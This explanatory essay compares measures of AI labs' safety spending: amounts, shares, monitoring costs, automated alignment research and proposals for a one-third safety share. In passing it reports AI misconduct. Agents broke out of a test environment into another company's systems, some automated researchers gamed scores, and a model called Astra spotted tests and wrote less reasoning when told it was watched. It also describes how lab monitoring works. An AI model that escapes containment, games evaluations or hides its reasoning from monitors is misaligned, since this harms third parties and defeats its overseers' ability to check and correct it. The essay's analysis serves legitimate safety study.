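# Safety Spending at AI Labs: Amount, Share and the Risk from Capabilities Spending

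## What is being compared: the amount, the share and the risk

An AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A lab's capabilities spending goes toward making its models able to do more, through larger training runs and experiments behind new training methods. Its safety spending goes toward making them less likely to cause serious harm, through work such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, studying what goes on inside it, and building controls that keep it within its instructions. Both kinds of spending can take the form of money, staff time or compute (computing power), which labs measure in chip-hours or in the money they pay for them.

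The harm at the centre of the debate is a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a system escaping its operators' control and doing irreversible damage. To judge how hard a lab is working to prevent one, a reader might look at the amount it spends on safety or at safety's share, which is safety spending divided by a larger total, such as all the lab's spending. The choice of that total, the denominator, matters a good deal. The amount and the share can rank the same labs in opposite order.

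### Two invented labs

Suppose a large lab spends $20 billion a year, 5% of it on safety, and a small lab spends $1 billion a year, 40% of it on safety. In this simplified example, both labs spend the rest on capabilities.

| | Large lab | Small lab | Large lab after growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $20 billion | $1 billion | $40 billion |
| Safety's share | 5% | 40% | 6% |
| Safety spending | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
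| Capabilities spending | $19 billion | $0.6 billion | $37.6 billion |

The large lab spends 2.5 times as much on safety as the small lab, but the share of its spending that the small lab puts into safety is 8 times as large. The widest gap is in capabilities spending, where the large lab spends about 32 times as much.

Suppose the large lab now doubles its budget and raises safety's share to 6%. Its safety spending rises from $1 billion to $2.4 billion, so it improves by both measures, though more by amount than by share. But its capabilities spending also nearly doubles, from $19 billion to $37.6 billion. Of the $20 billion in new money, $1.4 billion goes to safety and $18.6 billion to capabilities, or about $13 for capabilities for every $1 for safety.

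The large lab could also have reached 6% by keeping safety spending at $1 billion and cutting capabilities spending to about $15.7 billion. Safety's share would be the same as in the growth case, but the lab would be building much less. So a rise in the share from 5% to 6% is consistent with a lab either rapidly expanding its capabilities work or cutting it back.

### Three questions and three positions

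It is hard to say which of the two labs is "better on safety", partly because people mean different things by the question. They may want to know which lab is more likely to cause a catastrophe, which adds more to the world's safety knowledge, or which cares more about safety.

The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on what a lab has built and on whether its safety work is good enough for that model. With 32 times the capabilities budget, the large lab very probably has the more capable model, and so more ways for things to go badly wrong, but it also does more safety work to prevent them. The small lab may not have a model that could do great harm even without safeguards. Spending is only a rough guide to capability, though. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the economics of AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that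 only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch points out that if most of the cost is exploration, a competitor who learns what works from the leaders can get similar results for a fraction of the money. The small lab's $0.6 billion might therefore buy a model much closer in capability to the large lab's than the ratio of 32 suggests.

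Contribution to safety knowledge, by contrast, depends on how much a lab spends, how well it spends the money and whether it publishes, but not on safety's share of its budget. The large lab starts with an advantage, because $1 billion pays for more research than $0.4 billion. A published method for catching a deceptive model is equally useful to an outside researcher whether the lab behind it spends 40% or 5% of its budget on safety. If the large lab keeps its findings to itself, the small lab may be adding more to what the rest of the world knows, even with less than half the money.

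Safety's share of spending looks like good evidence of how much a lab's leaders care about safety, just as a gift of 40% of a modest income impresses more than a gift of 5% of a large one. It isn't proof, because leaders who sincerely believe the danger is slight, or who can't find enough good safety researchers to hire, will spend a low share without being callous, and a high share may partly reflect a wish to please regulators or recruits. Leaders' concern also doesn't lower the odds of a catastrophe unless the work it pays for is any good.

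The answers can differ. The small lab's leaders could care more about safety, while the large lab adds more to the world's safety knowledge and is still more likely to cause a catastrophe. A critic who points to the 5% and calls the large lab dangerous has some evidence about its priorities, but needs a further argument to show that it is dangerous. If the lab's spokesman replies that $1 billion is more than anyone else spends, he addresses neither the lab's priorities nor the danger.

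There are three views on what to look at in a lab's budget. On the amount view, the measure is how much safety work a lab pays for, since a good safety result is equally valuable whatever else the lab spent that year. On the share view, the measure is safety spending relative to the size of what the lab is building, since a bigger programme needs more safety work to keep it under control. On the capabilities view, capabilities spending drives the risk, so a lab can increase both the amount and the share it spends on safety and still become more dangerous.

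Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, came close to the capabilities view in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that the acceleration of AI progress matters because it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". His remark was about the speed of progress. It leads to the capabilities view only if more capabilities spending makes progress faster, which is plausible but not something he claimed. He also didn't say that safety work can't keep up.

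### Hazard, elasticity and spillover

Three terms make it easier to say where the positions part ways.

The hazard is the probability per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Suppose a lab's hazard is 1%. Because the risk recurs every month, the chance of a catastrophe is about 11% over a year and about 45% over five years. A lab can therefore be dangerous because its hazard is high or because a modest hazard lasts a long time. In the growth case, the $1.4 billion of new safety spending presumably lowers the large lab's hazard, and the $18.6 billion of new capabilities spending presumably raises it. Any formula for the hazard has to specify how large each effect is.

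Elasticity is a term from economics for the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. The one that matters most here is the elasticity of the need for safety work with respect to capabilities spending. Say the large lab's original $1 billion of safety spending was just enough for the models it was building. Its capabilities spending then nearly doubles. If the elasticity is one, the need for safety work nearly doubles too, to about $2 billion, and the lab's $2.4 billion covers it with something to spare. If the elasticity is two, the need goes up almost fourfold, to about $3.9 billion, and the lab has fallen well behind in a year when both of its safety measures improved. (This assumes that the elasticity stays constant over the whole range, and that dollars of safety spending buy safety work at a steady rate. Neither is obvious.)

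A spillover is a benefit that one lab's research gives to other labs, or that safety research gives to capabilities. If the small lab can use half of what the large lab learns about safety, it gets $0.5 billion worth of research for free, which is more than it spends on safety research itself. This supports the amount view. But safety research can also make a model more useful and easier to sell. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers tends to make it both better behaved and better at doing what customers ask. When that happens, some of the $1 billion in the safety column also pays for capabilities, so the two columns are less distinct than they look in the table.

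### What real labs spend

The invented budgets are realistic in size. Anthropic's total operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), and $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The large lab's $20 billion falls between the two. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute alone in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

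AI labs also routinely double their budgets. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Within three years, Anthropic has gone from roughly the small lab's size to well past the large lab's. Spending that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, doubling in a little under eight months.

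The best comparison of how AI companies spend their money is a breakdown that Epoch AI published in February 2026. It covers Anthropic and two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts because they went public in January 2026. In the table, "research compute" means the compute a company uses to develop models rather than to serve customers.

| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
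|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, together with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

At all three companies, compute cost more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. Epoch's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* stresses this result because AI companies offer some of the highest pay in the technology industry.

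The Anthropic column needs correcting. Epoch had only press reports to work from and called its estimates for the company "somewhat speculative". According to the prospectus, which came out later, compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of the $12.65 billion total, or 58%, where Epoch's figures imply 70%. Epoch's compute estimate was close, but it put everything else at $2.9 billion when the actual figure was $5.3 billion. Epoch had worked back from a projected loss before interest, tax and depreciation, which may explain some of the gap. The corrected share is closer to those of MiniMax (57%) and Z.ai (62%). In the first nine months of 2026, compute and infrastructure made up about 55% of Anthropic's operating expenses.

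Some of that compute has little to do with the contest between safety and capabilities. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The invented labs have no customers, but a real lab's safety share will look smaller if the total includes the cost of serving customers.

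Spending on staff is harder to determine, because the figures for Anthropic combine salaries with other costs. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and its compute bill for nine months was $18.8 billion, or roughly $3.5 million per employee. A head count of safety researchers is therefore a poor guide to safety spending. A lab could assign a fifth of its technical staff to safety but give them only a twentieth of its research compute. Safety's share of compute is also hard to measure, because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Someone has to decide which jobs count as safety before a share can be published. The company has begun to do this with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how it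 allocates compute.

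## The case for judging a lab by the amount it spends on safety

The main argument for judging a lab by the amount it spends on safety is that much of the money buys knowledge that more than one lab can use. A weaker argument is that amounts are easier to compare than shares, since there is no denominator to argue about.

### Safety knowledge as a shared good

Suppose the large lab from the opening section spends $10 million finding a way to train models not to lie under pressure. It publishes the method, and nine other developers adopt it. Ten developers' models are now more honest, and they would be just as honest if the small lab had spent the $10 million instead. Economists call such a good non-rival, because one lab's use of it leaves just as much for the others.

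Safety methods also build on one another. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's early statement of its strategy, gives an example. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings, "really" was safety research, since it also has commercial value. Anthropic thought it was, partly because later methods depended on it. One of these was Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles.

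Safety research doesn't help other labs if the lab that did it keeps the method secret. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. That is a respectable reason, but many safety methods are also training methods, and some improve the product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, allows the company to redact details of its training methods from the risk reports it publishes. A lab probably has the most reason to withhold the safety results with the most commercial value.

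People who judge a lab by the amount it spends on safety can point to the work that labs do release. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton released the code from *A3* for an agent that finds and reduces safety failures in language models with little human help. They did the work partly through an Anthropic fellowship. Secrets also leak, and Scott Alexander observes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that most advances in training methods spread quickly between countries or get stolen. A method that stays secret still protects the models of the lab that found it, and if the lab is large, those may be the models that most need protection.

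Publishing a method doesn't make rivals adopt it, since they have to spend engineers' time on it and may lose some performance. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says recruiting can make them more interested. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that once a few have done so, those companies take much more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite the practice to look like a good cultural fit, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. He also thinks Anthropic's standard is far too low, so copying it wouldn't be enough.

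Amodei's evidence is anecdotal, and it concerns practices that job candidates can see from outside. They may not be able to see that a lab has a better way of training a model against deception. Anthropic now doubts how far its example reaches. In its 2026 policy, it separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and explains that any one developer has a limited ability to make the industry safe.

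A good deal of safety spending pays for things other than research. The protections Anthropic lists against weapons misuse include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls and payments to outsiders who find weaknesses. These mostly protect the lab's own products, and some of them cost more as more people use the models. So the argument from shared knowledge supports counting the research budget, but gives much less reason to count the rest.

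### Costs that stay the same as training runs grow

To find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, a lab needs biologists, test questions and people to run the tests. These needs are roughly the same whether the model cost $1 billion or $50 billion to train.

Alexander estimated the cost of safety testing while asking whether safety rules would make America lose its lead over China. He was considering laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the biggest companies to disclose their safety policies and test for dangerous abilities. The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research already do similar tests, and he estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. Since companies pay higher salaries, he allowed $25 million for a lab to do the same work. He guessed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost between $25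 billion and $75 billion to train. At the bottom of that range, testing adds about a thousandth to the cost. People who work at AI labs told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of 1%.

His figure for the training run looks too high. OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 was about $16 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that little of its research compute goes into final training runs. If a run costs $2.5 billion, $25 million is 1% of it, not counting the delay. But this correction somewhat supports the argument about fixed costs, because it raises the share tenfold while the lab runs exactly the same tests.

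If two labs each spend $25 million on safety, that is 2.5% of the cost of a $1 billion training run for one and 0.05% of a $50 billion run for the other. Ranking them by share would make the first look fifty times as careful, although they spend the same amount. Some safety work also has a fixed cost. A company that puts 40% of a $50 million budget into safety has $20 million, which won't pay for Alexander's $25 million testing programme. MiniMax was spending at a rate of about $420 million a year in 2025, and the programme would have taken about 6% of that.

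How much of a lab's safety bill is really fixed? Write *F* for the fixed part, *C* for the cost of the training run, and *v* for the safety cost that each extra dollar of training brings with it. The lab then needs to spend

*S* = *F* + *vC*

on safety, and as a share of the run that is *F*/*C* + *v*. As runs get bigger, *F*/*C* shrinks towards zero and the necessary share settles at *v*. The fixed-cost argument is strong if *v* is close to zero.

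There are reasons to think the cost isn't fixed. Delay, which Alexander's informants mentioned, costs more when more money depends on the result. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* also warns that evaluation methods "become outdated within months". Replacing them is still a fixed cost, paid more often, unless each new generation of models also needs harder and longer tests. Alexander's figure of a thousandth also covers only disclosure and testing. That work may reveal that a model can help build a weapon, but the figure leaves out the work of stopping it from helping and the research that might make a model trustworthy, so it can't serve as an estimate of what safety costs.

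### The argument from access to frontier models

Some research may be out of reach for a small lab whatever share it spends on safety. In 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need large models:

- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some methods work only on large models, among them Constitutional AI and debate (in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge).
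- Researchers worry mostly about future models, so they need to see how safety methods and model behaviour change with scale.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, it will probably take large models to demonstrate it.

If this is right, some of a lab's capabilities spending is an input to its safety work. The large lab's $19 billion builds the systems its safety researchers study. Judging the lab by the share it spends on safety would count that money against it, even though some of it supports safety research. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty with this argument, writing that it had to avoid speeding up dangerous technology in the name of safety, but also couldn't let caution leave the most safety-conscious researchers far behind the frontier.

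Anthropic's current version of the argument focuses more on what happens to a lab that stops. According to the 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones "would lose their ability to do safety research". *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, also describes how safety work depends in practice on a lab's ability to keep developing models, listing a shortage of compute and a botched training run among the threats to the company's safety work.

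Even if safety researchers need frontier models, it doesn't follow that they have to work for a company that builds them. Amodei has proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That would let some outsiders study frontier models without spending billions on training. But their job would be to check on the lab, which is narrower than doing research with the freedom to retrain its models.

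The Indian Express also quotes Amodei as writing that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, safety researchers already have plenty to study and mainly need more time. His claim is compatible with the 2026 policy, since none of the labs would lose its place at the frontier if they all slowed down. But it weakens the case for building a much larger model next year to learn from it.

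One of Anthropic's 2023 reasons was that large models differ from small ones in sudden, unpredictable ways. That is a good reason to study large models, but also a reason to doubt that lessons from this year's model will hold for next year's. Anthropic can answer that researchers should check their methods at each new scale, but they would then find out what had changed only after someone had built the model.

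### A test of whether compute buys safety results

The amount a lab spends on safety is a good measure only if the money produces results, and it may not, because good safety researchers are scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described progress on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) as "bottlenecked by human researchers". They built AI agents that outperformed people on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. If agents can do this kind of work on other safety problems, a lab can get safety results by spending money on compute.

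Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on ten kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the data it is processing |
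| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Says something it "knows" to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
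| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and five worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of attempts so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Claude, checked the code. The agent then trained a small open model, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The rules barred them from using test data and from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

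The score is the fraction of the gap to perfect performance that the training closes. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half its gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the best methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging evidence against another objection to treating safety knowledge as a shared good, that a method found on one model may not work on the next. However,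 the jump from a model with 2 billion parameters to a frontier model is much bigger.

For comparison, 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as the authors acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well a method works. In Anthropic's headline comparison for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic puts the advantage of the agents' best method over the best human proposal at 20%.

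The difference in price is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960, where the same 240 hours of human work would cost $36,000. (The $960 leaves out the chips used for training and the people who designed the benchmarks.)

So on problems like these, spending on compute produces safety results at low cost. This supports judging a lab by the amount it spends, but it also makes the amount harder to interpret, because a lab that moves work from people to agents could do far more safety research while spending less on it. We also can't infer that ten times the money would produce ten times the results, since the agents stopped early when their scores levelled off.

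A smaller experiment supports the argument from access. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run that test without access to an unreleased model. Most of the main study, however, needed only small open models and a frontier model that anyone can pay to use.

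Chen and colleagues limit these findings to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Those measures only approximate how a model behaves in use, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They checked for lost capability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by roughly 10 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed, but a rival lab might well hesitate to adopt one. Harder failures may also appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each experiment much slower and more expensive. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revision's more cautious title drops "reliably"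 and adds "well-characterized".

The monitors also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was crude, such as resubmitting the same method hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), are more worried about honest mistakes. Much alignment research has no benchmark, so people have to judge whether an argument or a safety assessment is sound. Agents that learn to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, according to the paper's abstract on the website of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Agents that share training data and weights may also repeat one another's errors, so agreement among a thousand of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people. A lab could then spend more, produce more safety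 research and end up confident in a dangerous model. *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a partial answer by suggesting that automated researchers work on the methods for checking research. That would help where experiments can show whether a check works, but it is less clear what it would do for questions that only human judgment can settle.

### Which question the amount answers

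The amount a lab spends on safety is most useful for judging how much the lab adds to the world's safety knowledge, but it overstates that contribution if the lab keeps some of its findings to itself. If a dollar of research is equally productive at both labs, and the small lab publishes everything it learns from its $0.4 billion, the large lab has to publish more than 40% of what it learns from its $1 billion to contribute more.

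The amount a lab spends on safety is a weaker guide to which lab is more likely to cause a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. Money can pay for careful training and better ways of looking inside a model, but a lab with an enormous safety budget can still release a model it should have held back. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had concluded that investing in risk prevention was not enough unless the growth of capabilities also slowed.

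The amount a lab spends on safety is a poor measure of how much its leaders care, because a rich lab can outspend a poor one without giving up much. When Amodei wanted to show that Anthropic took the risks seriously, he cited a share rather than an amount, writing that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to them.

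## The case for judging a lab by safety's share of its spending

Safety's share of spending helps in judging whether a lab's safety work is keeping up with its growth, as well as how much its leaders care about safety. A lab that doubles its training and experiments may need twice as much safety work to keep them under control. If so, last year's safety spending would be too little, and the lab would have to double it to keep safety's share constant.

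### Safety costs that grow with activity

AI agents are models that act on their own through software tools, for instance by writing and running code. A lab that runs twice as many agents has twice as much behaviour to monitor. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, puts the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to training it.

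Simple detectors monitor the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. When they detect something worrying, automated investigators use more compute to check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

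At first OpenAI required this monitoring when a model at least as capable as its Sol model used tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or evaluations. It extended the requirement to all other tool use by Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, after finding that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external deployment. So the cost of monitoring can rise because a lab runs more agents or because it decides to monitor more of what they do.

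The 20% is monitoring's overhead on the compute OpenAI monitors, not safety's share of all its compute. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. If a lab monitors inference that takes up 30% of its compute, a 20% overhead comes to just under 6% of the new total. Even a lab that monitored everything would use only a sixth of its compute for monitoring. The figure also leaves out safety research and most testing.

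Still, this kind of cost is very different from the fixed cost of testing a model for weapons knowledge. Take the two invented labs from the opening section, and suppose that half of each lab's capabilities spending pays for inference that it has to monitor. At a 20% overhead, the large lab needs $1.9 billion for monitoring, almost twice its entire safety budget. The small lab needs only $60 million of its $400 million safety budget. So the large lab can't afford to monitor its own agents, even though it spends more on safety. On these assumptions, a lab of any size has to put about 9% of its spending into monitoring before it does any other safety work.

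The 20% may not last. Much of the cost presumably depends on how often the cheap detectors trigger the expensive investigators, which better detectors would do less often. OpenAI already finds that the cost varies considerably by type of work. The argument also covers only protective work, because a lab that runs twice as many agents doesn't need twice as many researchers studying how models represent a lie.

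### Methods that stop working

Safety research may also have to keep up because its results can stop applying to newer models. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026), of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Its good behaviour in tests was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. OpenAI's new investigators rely partly on that log, so a monitoring method that detected bad behaviour in an earlier model might miss it in Astra.

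OpenAI has had to redo some of its protections. Before the Hugging Face incident, it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some training and inference with tools. It has since restructured its research systems to cut whole computing clusters off from the internet, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Constantin reports that much of the existing version dates from 2023.

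There are general reasons to expect more of this. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argued that more capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in oversight, for example by producing false but convincing output. Larger models are also harder to interpret, and some kinds of robustness get worse with scale, though others improve.

But this requires safety's share to stay constant only if the cost of redoing safety research for each new generation of models rises about as fast as the cost of developing the models (an elasticity of about one). If a lab has to redo all its safety research at $500 million a time, and each generation costs four times as much to develop as the last, safety's share can fall by nearly three quarters each generation with no loss of protection.

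In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) builds a similar assumption into a formal model. The rate at which a lab gains safety knowledge in the model depends on the share of its compute that goes to safety research, whatever the amount. A lab whose compute doubles every six months therefore has to double its safety compute every six months to keep learning at the same rate. If safety research works this way, the share is the right thing to look at. But Gan assumes that it does, and the cheap automated research described in the last section is some evidence that more compute produces more results.

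### What a lab gives up

The share would still be evidence of a lab's priorities even if safety costs didn't grow at all. As Gan describes it, when a lab uses compute for safety research, it can't use that compute to serve customers or advance the frontier. The model starts with 50% of the lab's compute going to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research.

This lab could raise safety research to a third of its compute by taking 63% of the compute that serves customers. If it took the extra from capability research instead, that research would lose 57% of its compute, and progress would slow by about a third at any given date and level of capability. The slowdown is smaller than the cut because Gan's baseline makes the pace of research proportional to the square root of the compute behind it. Either change would hurt the lab, and a lab ten times as large with the same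 starting allocation would face the same percentages.

A dollar amount can't be read this way, since a billion dollars is 5% of the large lab's budget and the small lab's entire budget.

The share is an imperfect signal, partly because it misses sacrifices other than spending. In August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The lost time may well have cost more than the monitoring, but no safety budget would include it. The share also leaves out the circumstances of the spending. Constantin reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the new monitoring, so the company is paying for it. But it took on that cost after its agents had attacked another company, and spending 20% to avoid repeating an accident shows less about a lab's priorities than spending 20% before anything has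 gone wrong.

### The demand for one third

The best-known demand for a particular share came from Bengio and colleagues, 25 researchers who included several of the most cited people in AI. In the version that *Science* published in May 2024, they called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. The demand covers two groups of problems:

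- Making AI reliably safe, which includes honest behaviour under oversight, robustness in new situations, understanding what goes on inside models, and reducing bias.
- Managing the risk that remains, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, assessment of risks to society, and defences against other people's misuse of AI.

This covers more than spending to prevent catastrophes. A company could count work on making its models fairer to different groups of users, which is worth doing but won't stop an agent from escaping.

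The paper only briefly explains why it chose a third. It describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities" and notes that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications at the time were about safety. The figure therefore reflects a judgment that the field was badly out of balance, not an estimate of what the necessary research would cost. It is also only loosely "comparable", since a company that spent the other two thirds on capabilities would be spending twice as much on them as on safety. The small invented lab already meets this standard, but the large one would have to raise its safety spending from $1 billion to about $6.7 billion.

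A fraction has one practical advantage over a fixed sum, which is that it rises with spending. By the paper's figures, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, so any dollar amount that seemed demanding in 2023 would have looked trivial by 2026.

Several of the same scientists had made the demand at the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held near Oxford in October 2023. In their statement, included in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment of one third" and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. Participants at a later meeting in Beijing repeated the call in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*.

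Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has since asked for slightly different things. According to BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), in June 2024 he wanted companies to spend 20 to 30% of their computing resources on studying how AI might escape human control, and he saw none that came close. In April 2025 he asked for "like a third" of their computing power. Taken literally, the 2025 request is much larger than the one in *Science*, because the total includes compute for serving customers. In Gan's starting allocation, a third of research compute is about 18% of all compute.

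CBS News asked the labs mentioned in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* how much of their compute they used for safety research, and none gave a number. In 2023, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its existing compute to one safety programme, and in 2026 a minimum share came back as a proposal for regulators to enforce. The share may be good evidence of a lab's commitment, but outsiders mostly don't know what it is.

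### Commitment and safety

Even if a lab could prove that a third of its research budget went to safety, anyone judging the lab would still need to know how it reached that share. During OpenAI's slowdown in August, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and the company moved safety and alignment work first. Safety's share of the research still running may well have gone up, even if nobody did more safety research than in July. The pause itself may have reduced the risk. But the share would also go up at a lab that ran out of money and laid off its capabilities researchers, and it would go down when a paused training run restarted, even though nobody had cut the safety budget.

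A high share can also be too little money. Hinton has compared releasing an AI model to releasing a drug, which requires a company to convince the US regulator with "about a billion dollars worth of work", as Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* quotes him. His figure describes medicines and isn't an estimate for AI. But if proving a powerful model safe cost anything like that, the small lab's 40% would pay for less than half of it, and MiniMax's entire 2025 budget wouldn't have covered it. Even if the people running such a lab were sincere, they would be releasing a model they couldn't show to be safe, unless it was too weak to do serious harm.

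OpenAI, a much richer lab, also showed commitment to safety without showing that its model was safe. Its pause is evidence that it will give something up for safety, and Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable. But Rodriguez also reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it after the pause anyway.

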